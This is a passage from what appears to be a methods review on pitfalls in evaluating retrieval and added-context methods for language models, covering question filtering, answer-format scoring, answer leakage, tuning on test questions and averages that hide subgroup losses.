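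Some researchers remove questions that models can already answer. *RECON* (2026), a test of agents' memory, gave 1,604 questions to three models without any supporting text and flagged those that at least two models answered correctly. Removing such questions makes it clearer whether a model used the text, but it also removes many of the questions on which added text could do harm. A test made only of questions that a model gets wrong can't measure how often added text turns a right answer into a wrong one, so it will overstate the benefit for ordinary users. Researchers can instead ask about private or very recent facts, as Sriram and colleagues did with business tasks. Models can't have learned these facts in training, so researchers don't have to select questions based on the model's mistakes.

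Some scores reward wording or format as well as correctness. Word-overlap scores can miss correct answers that use different words, as probably happened in the medical study by Nourbakhsh and colleagues. Strict format rules cause similar errors. Mahadi and colleagues scored Qwen3.5 2B on the same exam questions in three ways. It got 4.0% when a program accepted only one exact answer line, 33.2% when the program accepted an answer letter anywhere, and 51.0% when they took the option letter that the model found most probable. After training that also taught the answer format, the model scored 54.0% by all three methods, so the apparent gain was 50, 21 or 3 points depending on the scoring method. Added text can change a model's format in the same way, so it's worth reading a sample of the answers marked wrong in each run.

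**Answers leaked into generated text.** A generated document may contain the answer because the model that wrote it saw the test in training, as Yoon and colleagues suspected happened with generated search queries. A correct answer helps a real user, but the test then overstates how often the method will supply one for new questions. Developers can check for this by separating results for generated texts with and without the correct answer, and by adding questions written after the generator's training ended. If a larger model writes the text, they should also try putting only that model's answer in front of the question. The prompt that generates the text must never include the reference answer.

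Developers who choose the number of passages, the confidence threshold or the prompt by what scores best on the test questions can mistake luck for a gain. Yeste and Rosso fixed the number of retrieved entries at two in advance. When they later tried one to seven, scores ranged from 0.269 to 0.285 with no trend, and that spread of 0.016 is larger than the 0.013 gain from retrieval in the same setting. Tuning on a separate set of questions avoids this problem, but any test becomes less reliable if it is reused for long enough, a risk that Mahadi and colleagues acknowledge for their 199 exam questions.

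Tuned settings can also be less stable than the accuracy gains they produce. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues trained a system to decide when to revise a draft answer, and chose its threshold on separate questions. Across nine versions, the gain in accuracy stayed between 0.98 and 1.53 points, but the share of drafts selected for revision ranged from 30% to 74%.

**Averages that hide harm.** Edogun and colleagues compared two ways of giving a chatbot a memory of long conversations. One stored short extracted facts, and the other searched the transcript. Over 1,985 questions, the facts led by 2.0 points, with 276 questions won and 236 lost ($p$ = 0.085). The small difference combined large ones in opposite directions:

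| Questions | Number | Lead for extracted facts | Won / lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| About dates and times | 321 | +25.5 points | 101 / 19 |
| Combining several facts | 96 | +12.5 points | 15 / 3 |
| About a single fact | 281 | +5.3 points | 51 / 36 |
| Open-domain | 841 | −0.5 points | 71 / 75 |
| Needing the speaker's own wording | 446 | −14.6 points | 38 / 103 |

Extraction turned phrases like "two weekends ago" into dates, which helped with questions about time, but it dropped descriptive words, such as "gripping" when a speaker described a novel. Comparable studies usually leave out the last group, and without it the lead would have been 6.8 points and highly significant.

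An average improvement can also come mostly from cases that the added context wasn't meant to help. Behnam and colleagues found that supplying the earlier messages marked as relevant improved a chatbot's replies, but 96% of the average gain came from replies that needed no memory of earlier conversations. Only 3.4% of users' messages depended on something outside the current thread, so the average was a poor measure of how much memory helped. On the replies that did use the marked messages, the improvement was about four times as large as the average. Developers who care about rare cases like these need to choose the groups before the test and include enough questions in each, because small effects are harder to detect in small groups.
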